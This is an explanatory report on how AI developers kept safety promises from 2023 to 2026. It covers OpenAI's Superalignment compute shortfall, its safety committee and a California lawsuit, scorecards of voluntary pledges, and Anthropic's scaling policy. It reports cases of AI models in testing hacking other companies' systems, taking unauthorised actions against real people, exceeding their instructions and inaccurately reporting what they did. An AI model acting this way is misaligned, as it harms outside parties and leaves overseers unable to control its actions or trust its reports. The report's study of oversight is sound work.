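The words "secured to date" limited the 20% to computing power OpenAI already had secured when it made the promise, though most people who heard the figure probably imagined a fifth of everything. If its total grew enough, OpenAI could have kept the promise in full while using 2% of its computing power on the problem, or even 0.5%. If most of the computing power could come in the fourth year, nobody could prove a breach before then.

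### Ten months of Superalignment

In its best-known paper, from December 2023, the team studied a small version of the problem of people supervising machines smarter than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, which made many mistakes. GPT-4 performed better than the weaker model, and with some adjustments it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well on the kind of data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

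But Kahn's sources, about six people who knew the team's work, said a lack of chips blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team's share never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for more capacity between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

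The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of chips began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If that source is right, OpenAI never seriously funded its promise, but if the other five are right, the promise depended on Sutskever's standing in the company.

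Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Sutskever made no public complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. Goldman (2024) reported that he also appealed to the remaining staff to change the company's culture. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other research groups. Fortune (2024) listed eight more safety researchers who had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman.

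OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the 20%. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike in a public post. They thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes. They also described a shift from theoretical work on how to control future models toward more testing of models under development.

The evidence that the team was short of chips is fairly strong, since Leike said so under his own name and several people backed him up. The exact share it received is less certain, because Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs or their equity. At the time, departing employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI made them sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused or broke it could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he hadn't known about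 this, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that it would change the paperwork.

### The merger of safety and research

Two smaller teams took up parts of the work. AGI Readiness advised on how well OpenAI and the wider world were preparing for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left. OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to keep staff focused on the company's founding purpose of benefiting humanity. It disbanded the team in February 2026 and made the team's head, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist".

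Closing a team doesn't always end its research. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that other teams were doing some of the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported from the courtroom. He also testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. That is many more than Superalignment ever had, though most of the groups he listed work on current models rather than on superintelligence.

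In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under the same executive as research. Mia Glaese became vice president of research and safety, a new post. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the reorganization was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

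Critics can see the merger as a loss of independence. One executive is now responsible for both the speed and the safety of research, so she can settle disputes that might once have reached Altman or the board. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit that autumn and complained that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough time to be careful (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

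Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, supports the worry that managers can get around internal checks. Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified about the company's Deployment Safety Board, saying that the model in question was not a huge risk but that OpenAI needed processes that people reliably followed (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Campbell was called by lawyers for Musk, who owns a competing developer. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she gave her "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company.

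The merger's defenders can reply that safety staff belong where researchers make the models. Altman and Brockman had argued in 2024 for close feedback between safety and the rest of research. The defenders gained a better argument in July 2026, because the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, were still in testing. A separate team that examined finished models would have been too late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage, from the first training runs to employee use and then public use. People outside the research department might find these reviews hard to carry out.

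Superalignment's history suggests that the merger took away less independence than it seems to have. That team had its own name, two prominent leaders and a public promise of computing power, but still couldn't get the chips. A safety group inside the research department could do better if it had a protected budget and the power to stop a training run, but OpenAI has not said whether Glaese's group has either.

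### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on May 28, 2024, 11 days after Leike's posts, and said it had recently begun training its next frontier model. PBS News included the departures as background in its report, and the committee certainly gave OpenAI something to cite when asked about them. But the start of a big training run is also a sensible time to review safeguards, so the timing is consistent with either reason for creating the committee.

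The first version of the committee was weak. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, led it, and the other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five employees also had seats, including the heads of safety systems and security and the new chief scientist. These employees were reviewing their own work, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI made the safety committee an independent committee of directors, chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, as members. Altman left the committee. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* explains that managers would now have to brief the committee on major models, and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until managers had addressed the committee's concerns. The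 committee had already reviewed the safety tests of o1-preview before the model launched.

#### Conditions from two states

The committee's powers became part of a legal agreement in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists what OpenAI agreed to instead:

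- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety.
- The committee can demand changes, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- Its chair can attend all meetings of the company's board but cannot be a member of it.
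- Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Most of this wasn't new. The memorandum describes the approval right as matching existing practice, and Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*). But OpenAI now has to warn the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, which it could previously have weakened whenever it liked.

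Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Critics have since asked whether the committee has the means to use its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, checked OpenAI against each condition in September. It rated the company compliant on the power to halt releases, but found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help the committee's part-time members. At that point Kolter was the only nonprofit director who wasn't also on the company's board. Two directors who joined in July sat on both boards and ran companies that were notable OpenAI customers. Taylor testified in Musk's lawsuit that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the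 nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

#### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government's centre for AI standards. He can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). His appointment therefore appears to meet Delaware's version of the last condition, which requires two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's version is slightly stricter because it requires someone who was already a director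 in 2025.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. A company that only wanted board members who would reassure the public would probably have avoided someone who says this publicly. But the appointment also lent OpenAI his reputation seven weeks after it had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Christiano said that joining was not an endorsement, and that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify from outside.

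The committee may also become a place for employees to raise concerns. Three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees asking the company to halt work on models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI later dismissed them but denies that their concerns were the reason (Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*).

### Which releases did anyone hold up?

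In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to answer under oath, and testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's statement in court is the best evidence that the committee has changed anything. It partly answers Weissman, and a false statement would have been risky for Kolter. But outsiders don't know whether each delay lasted two days or two months, or whether OpenAI changed the models during it. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it never asked for anything expensive. Staff may also run more thorough tests because they know Kolter will ask for the results, an effect that a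 list of delays would not show.

OpenAI has announced other delays itself.

| When | What OpenAI held up | Public explanation | Committee's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A model that anyone could download | Altman: more safety tests | Unknown |
| Before mid-May 2026 | Two unnamed models | Kolter, under oath | Formally asked for both delays |
| August 2026 | Development and release of Astra | OpenAI: possible "critical" hacking ability | Unknown |
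| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Jain: model exceeded its instructions too often | Unknown |

The downloadable model might be one of the two Kolter mentioned, but no public evidence links it to either. Altman said the company wanted to get it right because it could not take such a model back after release (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*), and the committee exists to review that kind of decision.

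The Astra delay has a clearer cause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety framework first published in 2023, requires the company to slow development of a model that reaches the "critical" level of danger until it has suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in hacking, and slowed its development, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The company followed a rule it had written years earlier, even though doing so was expensive. It also paused some AI training for two weeks and said that new safeguards would increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune (2026).

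OpenAI might have slowed down even without a framework, because the White House and the press were watching it closely after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach, though the breach had made them more urgent. Not For Private Gain also noted that OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached the critical level. OpenAI had not done so, and had to work out the safeguards as it went along. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

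Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was the first release that the merged safety and research department is known to have held back. Jain said on September 28 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and for telling users accurately what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and that Brockman was due at a White House meeting of AI executives the next day. So the merged department can stop a release, at least when OpenAI has much to gain from a reputation for caution, but it is harder to say whether it would do so at other times. Anthropic had no committee like OpenAI's when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April, which suggests that dangerous models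 and public pressure can be enough to stop a release.

In November, OpenAI wrote that its internal advisory group "may" review safety decisions and that the committee may oversee them. That wording doesn't require the committee to review any particular model. The committee's power to halt releases also does little to prevent harm that happens before a release. Kolter's committee is supposed to oversee development as well, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told it about the warning signs before the July breach.

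### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Thirteen months earlier, his office had agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring, partly in exchange for the committee's powers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing, without proper safeguards, models it knew were dangerous. He called the Hugging Face breach the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

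California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these cases come from the company's own reports and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it can prove. The defendants include the nonprofit foundation, whose committee is supposed to oversee the company's safety work.

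OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major developer had found. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July, published detailed reports on the breach and cooperated with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations.

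If the case goes to trial, it may reveal more about the committee than OpenAI has chosen to disclose. The public learned of the two delays only because Kolter took the witness stand in Musk's lawsuit. California's lawyers could ask what OpenAI told the committee about the 80 cases and what the committee did about them.

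## Pledges to governments and the scorecards that checked them

OpenAI's agreement with California is unusual because the state can act on it. Most promises AI developers have made to governments are voluntary. Developers have signed several such pledges since 2023, and none sets a penalty for breaking it. Governments have mostly left academics and campaigners to check whether companies keep these pledges. The most thorough check, a 2025 study of 16 companies, found public evidence that they had kept about half of their promises to the White House, but it could not show whether the promises had changed what the companies did.

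### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Two of the commitments concern safety before release. Companies would have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and would share information about risks with each other and with governments. Two concern security. Companies would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it, and would reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four, on public trust, cover marking AI-generated images and sound, reporting what models can and cannot do, studying harm to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

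The companies said they would keep this promise until regulations on the same issues came into force. But the July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that released a slightly weaker model could say the promise didn't apply. The tighter September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Seven had not signed the White House commitments, including Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say in it which risks it would find intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The promise to publish was easier to check than most of the White House list because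 it specified a document and a deadline. However, each company chose its own limits and could rewrite them later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### Turning a promise into points

For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, based on the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 signatories on each item. They counted only evidence that a company had itself published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They read blog posts, technical reports, system cards and policies, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed.

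Each item had a written standard. To get the point for internal red-teaming, for example, a company had to show that its tests covered misuse, harm to society and national security. Apple described its red-teaming but not the risks it had tested for, so it did not get the point. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole group settled the rest by discussion and blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments, since it is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children".

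Google's score for public reporting shows how this worked.

| Item | What Google had published | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test results in the technical report on its Gemini model | 1 |
| Limitations | A short section at the end of that report | 1 |
| Appropriate uses | A list of intended uses in the system card | 1 |
| Inappropriate uses | A policy on prohibited uses | 1 |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for potential misuse | 1 |
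| Risks to society | Tests for these in the technical report | 1 |
| Results of adversarial testing | Three kinds of outside testing mentioned, but no results | 0 |

That is 6 points out of 7, or 86%. Adding Google's points for all eight commitments, in the order the White House listed them, gives its overall score:

(2 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 2) / 30 = 23 / 30 = 76.7%

A short section on limitations earned as many points as a whole set of safety tests. Commitments with more items also count for more, so public reporting makes up 7 of the 30 points and rewards for reporting flaws make up 2. If every commitment counted equally, Microsoft would move ahead of Google, by 74% to 72%.

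### What the companies scored

The average was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%.

| Commitment | Items | Average | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every risk on the list |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement to share non-public information with the government |
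| Guarding model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research on harm to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
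| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. Both averages are poor, though companies may have good reason to disclose little, since a detailed account of their defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that at least one company had published something on each of the three items.

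The 92% for marking AI-generated content is less impressive than it looks, because half the companies made no models that produce images or sound and the researchers gave them the points by default. Anthropic got four points this way. Without those items, its overall score would fall from 80% to 77%.

#### Early signers and Forum members

The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Members averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than the September group, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%.

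These two results are mostly the same result, because six of the seven July signers were also Forum members. They don't establish that joining a safety body early makes a company behave better. The seventh signer, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Signing early may therefore have done little by itself, though Inflection is a poor test because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

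Forum membership alone also earned a company two of the rubric's points on sharing information, worth 6.7 percentage points. The gap between members and non-members was about 34 percentage points, so this explains a fifth of it at most. The rest of the gap could come from the kind of company that joins. Forum members have big research departments that publish a lot anyway, and reporters and politicians watch them closely. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July signers' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. King and Lenox faced the same selection problem with Responsible Care, but they had ten years of emissions data, while Wang and colleagues had one set of scores.

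### What the scores leave out

Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, so a company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero for weight security, even though only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company was doing something that worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material there.

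OpenAI's first place shows how much a public record can miss. The evidence covers 2024, when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after failing to give it the promised computing power. OpenAI lost the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, but that was only one of 30 points, and it kept the point for advancing safety research.

The scores are even weaker evidence of what the companies would have done without the pledge. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but a company selling a model would do that anyway. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* noted in November 2024 that it was unclear whether the White House pledge was the only reason for the companies' efforts. FedScoop asked all 16 whether they would keep their promises under President Trump. Only a handful commented publicly, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined. Trump later rescinded Biden's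 executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need the same scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed, but Wang and colleagues had neither. They recommended that companies report what they had done about a commitment six months after making it, partly so that outsiders could tell whether anything had changed. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its actions next to each commitment, but noted that such a page doesn't prove the actions are enough.

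### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, three months after the study's cut-off date, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, the report it had promised. Google labelled the model "experimental" and called it its most intelligent yet. Paying subscribers and developers got access first, and people with free accounts got it within days.

Google had told the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests. In Seoul it had promised to be open about how it was carrying out its safety commitments. When TechCrunch asked about the missing card in early April, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said that Google had tested the model for safety and used experimental releases to gather feedback. She said Google would publish the card when the model was generally available.

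Google published a six-page card 22 days after the release, on April 16. Critics complained that it left out the results of tests under Google's own safety framework. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Fortune that such thin documentation pointed to a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

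Whether Google broke its promise depends on what counts as a release. The White House commitments set no deadline for the report and did not say whether an experimental version needed one. Google defined release as general availability, which came in June, so by that definition the card was two months early. But anyone could use the model by the end of March, and calling it experimental did not change the harm it could do. Google seems to have defeated the purpose of its promise, though it did not clearly violate the wording.

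The 2025 study would have missed this even with a later cut-off date. Its rubric covered whether Google had reported on its flagship model, but not how soon. The study used Gemini 1.0, from December 2023, as that flagship.

Google did better later. It released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a system card, and published a separate report on tests under its safety framework. The criticism may have helped, but Google would have had reason to change even if it had never promised anything. By then, the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models had started to apply, and California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model from January 2026.

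### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes a broader scorecard, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators covering risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling very capable AI, governance and information sharing. Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also sent companies a questionnaire.

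| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |

Anthropic has made safety central to its brand, and OpenAI has often presented itself as careful too. Meta and xAI have relied on safety branding much less. The gap in their index scores is evidence against the most cynical view, that such branding has nothing to do with conduct, because there would be no reason to expect a gap if that were true. The older study points the same way for Meta, which scored 66.7% against Anthropic's 80%. It has no score for xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments.

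But the index can't show that Anthropic's promises made it safer. A founder who cares about safety may both advertise it and hire people to work on it, and the hiring would have happened without the advertising. The index also gives credit for things that safety-branded companies tend to produce, such as published frameworks. And a C+ is a low grade, given by people who think the whole industry is unprepared. No company scored above a D on plans for controlling very capable AI.

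A better comparison would look at what the models do. In August 2026, Meta became the third big developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. So the best and some of the worst performers in the index had this kind of accident. In its own tests in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

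These numbers don't show that Anthropic is the more dangerous company either. The British institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and it said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. Companies that look harder for accidents will also find more of them. Grades and accident counts can't isolate the effect of a safety promise unless every developer faces the same tests and there is some record of how hard each company looked.

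### New pledges in 2026

The accidents led to a new round of promises. On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a framework for government review of frontier models. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and several officials will run the review instead of a single agency. The government does not plan to publish the framework, which leaves outsiders unable to score companies against it. Nolan's source said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk", the terms that determine which models the framework covers, had a clear definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public.

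#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is public and one page long. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed a pledge in 2023.

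The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls are working and gets problems fixed
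- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards, and accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

As signed, the Accord contained no test of compliance. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and does not say what an auditor must examine. Companies can pick their own auditor. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, still calls the Accord a positive step in many ways and argues that public promises could give the Federal Trade Commission grounds to act against a company that broke them.

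The nearest thing to a test came on December 3, when the White House announced dates it had agreed with the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting controls in place |
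| January 31, 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance (the companies "will aim to" do this) |

The milestones are more specific than most of the 2023 list because outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But they all concern setting up bodies and procedures, so a company could meet every one and still release a model that hacks its customers. Responsible Care had the same weakness, and adding outside auditors did not noticeably help.

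The Accord also calls for things some companies already had. OpenAI has had an independent board committee on safety since 2024, and METR was already working inside Anthropic. Compliance will be more informative at a company that has to create a committee or let in an assessor for the first time.

#### Paris and Dumfries House

On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to carry out outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it.

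The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence are even vaguer. King Charles invited about 60 people from the technology industry to his house in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then held confidential talks to draft the text. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic took part. The ten principles came out on December 4 at a Buckingham Palace reception, as Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported.

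According to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*, the principles call for rigorous testing before release and international "red lines", particularly on biological weapons. They also call for humans to remain responsible for decisions about killing, criminal convictions and access to healthcare. A government could turn several of these into law, but the principles are not binding. According to Ditchley's announcement, carried by IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. In the same announcement, George Osborne of OpenAI said that developers must "ensure that safety sets the pace of progress". No outsider could show that OpenAI had failed to do that, so the statement barely constrains the company.

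### The government's own testers

Several of these pledges depend on a small office in the US Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In the 2025 study, all 16 companies got a point for joining a consortium the institute ran. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with the government by agreeing to let the institute test their models.

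CAISSI is poorly equipped to do this work. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

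Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. OpenAI has called for more funding and support for the centre, which is to its credit, but asking the government to spend more requires little of the company.

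If CAISSI is weak, the companies' promises are worth less even when they keep them. A developer can hand over a model on time, as promised, to an office without enough people to test it properly. If the office finds something alarming but publishes nothing, customers and investors won't know. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if companies are also encouraged to set up internal evaluations and hire their own evaluators. The Accord gives CAISSI no role. In early November the White House had still not said how it would monitor compliance, and in December members of its AI task force met the six companies to set the dates.

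## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit asked companies to write safety frameworks. It promised in the policy to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. The policy probably led Anthropic to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 than it otherwise would have. But Anthropic also loosened several requirements shortly before they would have applied. It withdrew the promise to pause in February 2026, having never announced a pause under it.

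### Levels, tests and a rule for stopping

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, because the model sometimes gave dangerous information but too unreliably to be much help. A model would reach level 3 if it either substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

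Each level came with two sets of safeguards. One protected the model's weights from theft, and Anthropic had to have it in place before training a level 3 model, because a thief could misuse even an unreleased model. The other had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. For level 3, the model had to give no seriously harmful help to leading experts who spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get it.

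Anthropic planned to test a model every three months, and also each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to design tests that would raise an alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. If D is the dangerous amount, a model that only just avoids the alarm has D/6. By the next test it has at most

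4 × D/6 = 2D/3

This is still below D, and training could grow by another half while staff ran the tests. If the alarm went off and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training unless it could show it was a false alarm.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it said that a competitor's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

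#### A promise specific enough to break

A year later, Anthropic checked its own record and found four lapses, which it lists on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the tasks named in the policy without updating it. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models noticeably less safe.

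These admissions show that the policy was much more testable than a general pledge to "take safety seriously", since it had specific requirements, such as a deadline that Anthropic missed by three days. But the public learned of the lapses only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. It doubled the interval between tests to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work, and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably.

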